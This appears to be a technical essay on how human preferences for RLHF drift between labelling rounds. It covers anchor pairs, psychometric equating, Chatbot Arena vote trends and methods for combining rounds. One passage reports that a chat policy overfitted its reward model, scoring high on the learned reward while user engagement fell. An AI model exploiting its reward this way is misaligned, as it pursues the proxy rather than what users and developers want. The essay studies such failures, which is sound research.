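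The experiment with three annotators shows how much a reward model's measured accuracy depends on who is judging. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, a reward model that ranks it first agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time. If we keep only the cases where three annotators agree, the model matches them 93% of the time, because three people are much more likely to agree on the popular response than on the unpopular one. A batch would therefore look easier to predict if its raters were more uniform or if the developer had removed disagreements.

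**Unfamiliar responses** can cause a reward model to fail in simulations even when the labeller never changes. Touvron and colleagues give such responses as their reason for refreshing their data. Meta released a new version of its social chat model before each of the last three batches in the table, so each batch could contain responses unlike those in the previous one.

**Changed preferences** are the remaining possibility. The accuracy of a reward model fitted in September fell once, within a month, and then stayed about the same. If annotators had steadily changed what they valued, it should have fallen with each later batch. The single drop is evidence against slow drift as the main cause, but not against an abrupt change in October or changes that later reversed.

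Accuracy near 50% doesn't rule out changed preferences. If annotators reversed their choices on half the pairs and kept them on the other half, a reward model that had been right 61% of the time would now be right on 39% of the first half and 61% of the second, for an average of 50%. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to the annotators' choices on the new pairs would also average 50%.

If the developer trains on enough comparisons from the new batch, accuracy could recover from any of these causes except closer pairs. The recovery in the table therefore doesn't show which of the other causes lowered accuracy.

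### What stable accuracy on old batches rules out

Nie and colleagues point to the steady scores on old batches as a sign that the batches don't conflict. Because each reward model was trained on the old comparisons as well as the new ones, the test measures whether one set of scores can fit all the batches at once. It doesn't measure whether a model would retain preferences it was no longer trained on.

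That does rule out some kinds of conflict. Suppose annotators in September preferred a playful answer to a plain one 73% of the time, annotators in December preferred the plain one 73% of the time, and both batches contained equal numbers of these pairs. A single reward model doesn't receive the month as an input, so it would score the two answers equally and do no better than chance on either batch. Widespread reversals of this kind would have lowered accuracy on the old batches, the new ones or both.

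But the reward model may be able to recognise the month from the responses. For example, September's pairs might compare no emojis with one, with annotators preferring one, while December's pairs compare two with three, with annotators preferring two. A flexible reward model can fit both batches with scores that rise up to one or two emojis and then fall.

Annotators might have liked a moderate number of emojis all along, or they might have liked emojis in September and grown tired of them by December, so that they would now prefer none to one. Both histories lead to the same comparisons and the same fitted reward. Under the second, the reward model misranks answers for current annotators whenever the policy goes back to writing answers with no emojis or one. Its accuracy on the September batch would still look excellent, because that batch is labeled with September's choices.

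Stable accuracy also can't reveal changes in the size of a gap, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

### When the learned reward and users disagreed

Nie and colleagues tested each public version without relying on annotators, in a seven-day experiment that randomly assigned users to the new model or the old one. They measured *breadth*, the share of days on which users engaged at all, and *depth*, the amount of engagement among those who did. Seven of the eight public versions increased breadth and seven increased depth, though not the same seven.

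Version 12 was the clearest failure. It raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, the highest rate for any version, but 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted the reward. The paper describes the two rates in one place as coming from the same kind of reward model on different prompts, and in another as coming from reward models trained on different traffic.

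They decided that the win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Their figures offer limited support for this threshold. Versions 11 and 14 exceeded it on user traffic, with win rates of 66.5% and 68.1%, but still increased depth by 18.2% and 11.2%. The gap between the two kinds of traffic separates version 12 from the successful versions better than the win rate does. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version.

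Version 12 could have failed without any change in what people wanted. A reward model that is inaccurate on unfamiliar responses would give the same result, as it did in the simulations with a fixed labeller. Users may also keep talking to a character for reasons that annotators would not reward, so even a perfect estimate of annotators' preferences might not predict engagement.

Nie and colleagues also trained two policies from the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first had 10.6% higher depth and 1.6% higher breadth. Changes in the annotators' preferences can't explain this difference, because it came from the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The result suggests that recent material can be more useful to a developer even if the target is fixed.

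### Public data and automated judges

Outside researchers can rarely repeat such analyses on the original choices. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons and an account of how it collected them. Meta released the Llama 2 models but not its 1.4 million comparisons. Touvron and colleagues supplemented Meta's own data with seven public datasets containing about 1.5 million comparisons, but more than two-thirds of these came from Stack Exchange, where the preferences reflect votes on answers people had posted rather than raters' choices between samples from a policy. The public comparisons that Anthropic and OpenAI had collected for training language models totaled about 356,000, a quarter as many as Meta's own.

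Published choices are of limited use for studying drift unless the records include the date, the model that wrote each response, the instructions raters had at the time and a way to link choices made by the same rater. With that information, a researcher could compare the same raters' choices on similar pairs in different weeks, or check whether a fall in accuracy coincided with a change in the instructions.

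Touvron and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human raters and ranks the responses. Both Meta projects trained their main reward models on human choices but used language models for part of the evaluation. Touvron and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second judge of their policies because their own reward model might favour those policies. Nie and colleagues used a language model to detect refusals, preachy responses and failures to stay in character.

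An AI labeller with fixed weights and a fixed prompt isn't subject to fatigue or turnover, and a developer can rerun it on last month's comparisons at little cost. But upgrading it or rewriting its prompt is like replacing every rater at once, so recording the labeller's version would matter as much as recording who the human raters were.

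## Comparisons repeated or linked across rounds

To check whether two rounds measured the same preference, a developer can save some of the first round's responses and reuse them in the second. An *anchor pair* repeats a first-round prompt with both of its responses, and a *linking pair* compares a saved response with a new one.

If the share of raters who pick the first response in an anchor pair changes by more than chance allows, something about the raters, their instructions or their circumstances must have changed, because the responses are the same. Linking pairs, unlike anchor pairs, show how raters see the new policy's responses, and they also join the comparison graphs of the two rounds. But raters judge each linking pair only once, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

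Two linking pairs can sometimes reveal a change in the raters indirectly. Suppose round-one raters prefer $b$ to $a$ 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1 under the Bradley–Terry model. In round five, raters compare a new response $c$ with both, and prefer it to $a$ 82% of the time and to $b$ 73% of the time. Those gaps are 1.5 and 1, so $b$ now seems to be only 0.5 above $a$. Either the raters have changed or the model doesn't fit these three responses. If the round-five raters also compared $a$ with $b$ directly, a result near 62% would suggest that the raters have changed, and one near 73% would suggest that the model doesn't fit.

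### An invented example with three anchor pairs

A developer might collect 400 judgements of each of three anchor pairs in round one and another 400 in round five, from different raters given the same instructions.

| Pair | Prefer first response, round one | Prefer first response, round five | *z* | Log-odds, round one | Log-odds, round five | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 2.4 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
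| 2 | 80% | 69% | 3.6 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 65% | 41% | 6.8 | 0.62 | −0.36 | −0.59 |

Here $z$ is the change divided by its standard error,

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_5}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/400}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares. If nothing had changed, $z$ would be beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in 20. All three pairs therefore show a change, although a developer with 20 anchor pairs should expect about one false alarm.

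On the first two pairs, the log-odds shrank to about 0.58 of their former size. A fall in choice sharpness would have this effect, since it multiplies every gap by the same factor. The close agreement between the two ratios may be partly chance, because their standard errors are 0.14 and 0.09. Combining them gives a range of about 0.42 to 0.73 for the common factor.

Careless raters would produce much the same results as a general loss of sharpness. If 38% of round-five raters clicked at random and the rest judged as before, the shares would be 62.4% and 68.6%. A developer can't distinguish the two explanations with four hundred judgements per pair, though the remedies differ, because people who click at random can be screened out.

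Neither explanation fits the third pair. If sharpness fell to 0.58 of its former level, 59% of raters should still prefer the first response, and random clicking could not take the share below 50%. The observed 41% is 3.6 standard errors below 50%. The raters' criterion probably changed, but this pair alone isn't enough to identify how. The facts may even have changed, for example if the first response named a champion who has since lost the title. Several pairs that differ in the same way would help distinguish a general change of taste from something peculiar to one prompt.

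These three pairs require 1,200 judgements per round. That would have been a large share of the 22,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected over about five weeks, but about half a percent of Meta's last weekly batch for Llama 2. Spreading the same number of judgements over more pairs would cover more criteria but would make a reversal on any single pair harder to see.

### Common questions in educational tests

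Examiners have a similar problem when two classes take different exams. If the second class scores higher, it may be the better class or have had the easier exam. In *test equating*, examiners often solve this by putting some of the same questions in both exams.

In the Rasch model, a standard model of test results, the probability that a person with ability $\theta$ correctly answers a question of difficulty $b$ is $\sigma(\theta-b)$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with people competing against questions. If an examiner fits each paper separately, each has its own free constant. Suppose the common questions come out 0.4 higher on the second paper's scale. The examiner subtracts 0.4 from all the difficulties and abilities on that scale, and the two classes become comparable. More flexible models let the unit of the scale vary too, and then the common questions have to fix a slope as well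 as a shift:

$$b^{(2)}=A\,b^{(1)}+B.$$

A shared question that lies far from this line no longer measures the same thing, perhaps because it leaked or because schools began to teach the topic. Examiners can remove it from the link and estimate the line again.

For anchor pairs, the log-odds take the place of the difficulties. If only sharpness has changed, then

$$\ell^{(5)}=A\,\ell^{(1)},\qquad A=\frac{s_5}{s_1},$$

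where $\ell^{(k)}$ is a pair's log-odds in round $k$ and $s_k$ is the sharpness. There is no shift $B$, because an even split means the same thing in both rounds, provided the developer randomises the order of the responses. In the example, the first two pairs lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 0.58 and the third lies far from it.

The method assumes that most of the common questions are stable, or at least that they don't all drift together. This assumption is a weakness in the example, because if both of the first two pairs compared a long answer with a short one, their log-odds could have shrunk because raters' preference for length weakened, even if they judged everything else as sharply as before. Examiners try to make the common questions a miniature version of the whole test. Anchor pairs should likewise cover many kinds of difference, including accuracy, tone, length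 and formatting.

Anchor pairs also go out of date. Those from round one may contain no headings or images, so they can't be used to check whether raters have changed their minds about those features. The developer can add new pairs in each round and compare neighbouring rounds, but the errors add up. Estimating the slope from two pairs like the first two in the example gives a relative error of about 13%. A chain of four such links, from round one to round five, would have an error of about 27%.

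### The same question with a different meaning

Psychometricians use the term *measurement invariance* for the requirement that a question works the same way in different groups or at different times. In the usual model, a person's answer to question $i$ is

$$x_i=\tau_i+\lambda_i\,\eta+\text{error},$$

where $\eta$ is the trait that the questionnaire measures, such as job satisfaction. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and the intercept $\tau_i$ is the answer to expect when the trait is zero. Comparing two groups' averages is legitimate only if both $\lambda_i$ and $\tau_i$ are the same in the two groups. Otherwise, one group might score higher because it reads the question differently.

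In preference data, $\eta$ corresponds to a response's quality. A change in the intercept is a change in the rater's leniency, which affects ratings but cancels when the rater chooses between two responses. Multiplying all the loadings by the same factor changes the sharpness of the rater's choices. If the loadings for different qualities change by different factors, the rater's criterion has changed and some choices can reverse.

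Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They add that checking each annotator's consistency can't detect this, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will agree with their own earlier answers.

Anchor pairs judged by different groups can reveal a difference in what the groups reward. If round-one raters reward information and round-five raters reward sympathy, their choices will differ on pairs where one response is more informative and the other more sympathetic. Psychometricians call the test for this *differential item functioning*. It matches the groups on the other questions, then checks whether they still differ on the question being tested. The invented example followed these steps by estimating the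 change in sharpness from two pairs and using that estimate to predict the third.

### People who judged the same responses twice

No developer appears to have published the results of anchor pairs across successive rounds of RLHF. Outside researchers can't easily produce similar results themselves, because the most widely used preference datasets rarely contain two judgements of the same output by the same person, as Ghafouri and colleagues note.

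The closest published test, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), is small. People compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants judged the same stored pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few cases that difference could be chance.

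An agreement rate of 68% doesn't imply that anyone's preferences changed. A rater who picks one response with probability $p$ on each occasion will agree with themself with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2,$$

which is exactly 68% when $p$ is 80%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to an ordinary reward gap of 1.39. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may have been ties instead of reversals. To separate changing preferences from noise, researchers could vary the delay. Noise should lower agreement as much after an hour as after three months, whereas drift should lower it further as time passes (memory of the earlier choice complicates this, since it would raise agreement at short delays).

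A developer fitting one reward for everyone may not mind if individual raters change their preferences. If as many raters switch from the first response to the second as switch the other way, the share preferring each response stays the same, and so does the fitted reward gap between them. Self-agreement measures how reliable individual raters are, while the share preferring each response in an anchor pair measures the target that an ordinary reward model fits.

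Repeated ratings can vary much more. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored responses from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response to the same prompt. One person rated a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 44 don't show how common inconsistency is. A person may also have used the scale differently on different days, which wouldn't affect a choice between two responses. But Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, meaning the person had no real opinion to report. In a comparison, such people would push the share choosing each response towards 50%.

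A developer might want to reword anchor pairs so that raters don't recognise them, but another of their analyses suggests that this is risky. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases where the same person rated two equivalent prompts with different wording. If rewording alone can shift ratings this much, a change on a reworded anchor pair proves little. It is safer to use the exact text with new raters, or to hide it among many other pairs.

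People seem more consistent when describing responses than when stating preferences between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on the kind of similarity. This can't be compared directly with an agreement rate for preferences, but it suggests that raters don't answer at random when they see a pair again.

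Asking people to confirm an earlier choice can't replace asking them to compare the responses again. The main experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* tested 50 people on 200 comparisons in which the experimenters swapped the recorded choice, and found that people can fail to notice the swap and justify a response they hadn't chosen. The same participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's public preference data only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported between crowdworkers and staff. The participants were different people recruited on a different site, and each pair had only one original label, so the lower agreement doesn't show whether the share of people preferring a response has changed since 2022. If 67% or 68% of people preferred the same response in every pair, both then and now, two randomly chosen people would agree about 56%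 of the time.

Two groups of raters can disagree more often about whether a pair is a tie than about which response is better. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained internal annotators with members of the public on the same 209 pairs and let both groups call a pair a tie. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite responses on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group preferred a response and the other called a tie.

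Some developers may already collect repeated judgements for quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a scheme that gives annotators duplicate pairs and monitors how often they agree with themselves. It assumes that a committed annotator is highly consistent over time. If the duplicates are weeks apart, a careful rater whose criteria had changed would look careless under this assumption. Removing such raters would make the remaining data look more stable than people's preferences are.

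### Unchanged models on a public platform

Chatbot Arena offers a much larger test, because it kept some old models in service while better ones joined. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and then pick one, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions. They estimated how the votes on each pair changed over time:

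| Outcome | Average | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of wins | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Visitors rejected the same models more often over time. Among the 14 pairs that received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, the average rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose for every pair. But when visitors picked an answer in 2024, they chose the stronger model's as often in August as in January. The 95% interval for the change in that share is ±1.9 points. Within that interval, the log-odds could have changed by at most about 12% if all the pairs are treated as one.

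This resembles the speech experiments, in which listeners gave good voices low ratings once the bad voices were gone. The threshold for an acceptable answer moved, apparently without changing the ranking of the models. This looks like a rescaling, in the sense used for raters above.

The 2023 record is less reassuring, because the stronger model's share fell by 9.4 points in its first months before partly recovering. A fall from 71% to 62%, for example, would cut the log-odds by 45%. Those months had few votes, on a small set of early models, so the drop is hard to interpret.

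Chen and colleagues also examined why rejections rose. Among visitors seen over at least a month, rejections of the same pair of models rose by 1.90 points a month, so new visitors can't be the whole explanation. First-time voters also rejected more often, by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. The log identifies visitors by network address, so one visitor may not always be one person. Visitors were not harsher after the platform had shown them stronger models in their previous comparison. This is some evidence against a short-lived contrast effect, though the test covered only rejections, not choices between the two answers.

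The main weakness is that the same pairs of models were compared repeatedly, but every vote involved a new prompt and two new answers. If prompts became harder, unchanged models would fail more often. Controlling for language, difficulty and subject barely changed the trend, which was still 1.30 points a month for easy, single-turn English prompts. But the public log contains no text, so nobody can check whether votes on identical prompts changed. A stable average could also hide reversals that cancel out, such as a growing preference for one model's answers on code and the other's on poetry.

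*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% by January 2025, while the share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The platform also stopped showing many old models. The paper describes a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, in which the mix of tasks changed gradually and one model was removed halfway through. The final Bradley–Terry ranking differed from the ranking with all four models kept in, although each model's chance of winning on each task stayed the same. An old model therefore links two periods fairly only if people keep comparing it on current prompts.

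The rising rejections can still affect a fitted reward, depending on how the developer handles them. In their ratings, Chen and colleagues count a vote that both answers are bad as half a win for each. Suppose the stronger model always gets 66.5% of the decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total. If every other vote counts as half a win for each model, the stronger model's overall win rate falls from 61.6% to 59.2%, and the fitted gap shrinks by a fifth. Raters who merely became harder to please would then look like raters with lower sharpness. Dropping the undecided votes avoids the problem here, but only because the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed constant.

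### Scores that vary over time

Statisticians have long fitted Bradley–Terry models to sports leagues whose teams improve and decline. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives every team a score that varies over time and requires the scores at any moment to sum to zero. Son and colleagues later applied the same model to responses.

A single week may have too few games to fit a model, so the estimate of the scores at time $t$ also uses games from neighbouring weeks. Each game gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from $t$, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model is fitted to the weighted win totals. The *bandwidth* determines how quickly the weights shrink.

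Suppose raters prefer A to B 80%, 70% and 60% of the time in three successive weeks, with equal numbers of comparisons. If neighbouring weeks get half the weight of the current one, the estimate for week two is correct at 70%, but the estimate for week one is 77%, because its only neighbour has a lower figure. A wider bandwidth reduces noise but makes this bias worse. The estimate for the latest week, which matters most to a developer, is biased for the same reason. The discounting method of Son and colleagues works like a smoother that uses no data from later weeks.

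Smoothing also makes Ford's condition for a finite fit easier to meet, because the games that connect the teams can come from different weeks. But scores that vary take more games to estimate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes about eight times as many games, rather than four times as many when scores are constant. The theory also assumes that every pair of teams keeps playing throughout the period, whereas most pairs in RLHF appear once.

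A change in preference scores between rounds can come from the models or from the raters. Choices determine only the product of the raters' sharpness and the difference in quality, so if the gap between two models' scores doubles, either factor could have doubled. The raters' criteria can also change. A policy's score can rise because it writes shorter answers or because raters begin to prefer short answers. More data and better smoothing won't separate these explanations unless something stays constant across rounds.

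Saved responses hold the text constant, and a labeller with frozen weights holds the judging constant. Requiring scores to sum to zero does not hold a response's score constant, because the score still depends on the other responses in the comparison. For example, an old response with quality 0 scores −1 when compared with one of quality 2, but −2 when compared with one of quality 4, even though neither the old response nor the raters have changed.

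Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses fixed items to solve this problem for automated evaluation. A company may use a language model as a judge to score its product's answers, and a falling score could mean that either the product got worse or the judge changed. Li has the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes in the product can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

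Testing anchors again and again creates a further problem. Li found that the common practice of running a significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. For an anchor pair with a known share of 70%, start with one unit of wealth and multiply it after each judgement by

$$1+\lambda\,(0.7-y),$$

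where $y$ is 1 if the rater picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the share is still 70%, the average multiplier is 1, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however often the developer looks. If the share has fallen to 62%, the best bet is $\lambda=0.38$ and wealth typically reaches 40 after about 250 judgements. Running a second series of bets against a rise keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

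In Li's tests, the method identified a switch to a different version of the judge in 60 of 60 runs. When the judge was instead given a stricter scoring prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs in which the main monitor had also been misled. These judges were language models, so Li could compute their initial scores on the whole anchor set exactly. With human judges, the initial share has to be estimated. An estimate from 400 judgements could easily be 70% when the true share is 67%, and the bets would then eventually signal a change that never happened.

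### Combining the rounds

Once a developer has comparisons from several rounds, there are at least four ways to turn them into one reward:

| Method | What it assumes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels equally | Raters' choices are the same in every round | Averages old and current preferences |
| Discount old labels | Older choices are less relevant, at a rate the developer sets | Discards information about older kinds of response |
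| Add a sharpness parameter for each round | Only sharpness changes | Can't represent a reversal |
| Score against a fixed reference response | The reference means the same thing to raters in every round | Hides changes in sharpness and becomes imprecise as responses improve |

The third pair in the invented example shows how the first three methods differ. Current raters prefer the second response, with log-odds of −0.36. Pooling puts the first response ahead, at +0.12. Giving each old label a quarter of the weight of a new one yields −0.17, which has the right sign but is too close to zero. A model with a sharpness parameter for each round, set by the first two pairs, fits a gap of +0.29 in round-one units. It predicts that the first response is preferred 57% of the time in round one and 54% in round two, while the actual shares were 65% and 41%.

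On the first two pairs, the sharpness parameter works best, since it explains both changes with one number. The developer can add it to the usual loss by multiplying each score gap by the sharpness of its round:

$$L(r)=-\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(s_{k_i}\big[r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]\Big),$$

where $k_i$ is the round of comparison $i$. Setting the latest round's sharpness to 1 expresses the reward in current raters' units, which matters when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is fixed. The other values need anchor pairs or a similar link.

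Chen and colleagues show that this kind of correction can work for absolute verdicts. For each model, they estimated how rejections changed each month using only pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted those changes from the model's results. This reduced the average rise across 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Four models still had a significant trend, so the shift wasn't quite the same for all of them.

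Comparing every response with one saved reference provides a permanent zero. But if new responses beat the reference 73% of the time in both round one and round five, while sharpness fell to 0.58 of its former level, the policy would appear to have made no progress even though its lead over the reference had grown from 1 to 1.7 in round-one units. A second saved response would reveal the change in sharpness, because the two references form an anchor pair. Using a single reference also brings back the problem from the misspecified case, where a response can do better against the reference than a rival does and still lose to that rival.

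A developer with good anchor pairs can use them to decide which old comparisons to keep. If the strength of preference on the anchor pairs changes between rounds only by a common factor, it can keep all the old comparisons and correct for the change in sharpness. If preferences reverse on one kind of pair, such as long answers against short ones, it can have current raters rejudge the old comparisons of that kind and keep the rest. This assumes the developer can recognise which old comparisons depend on the changed criterion, which is harder when responses differ in several ways at once.
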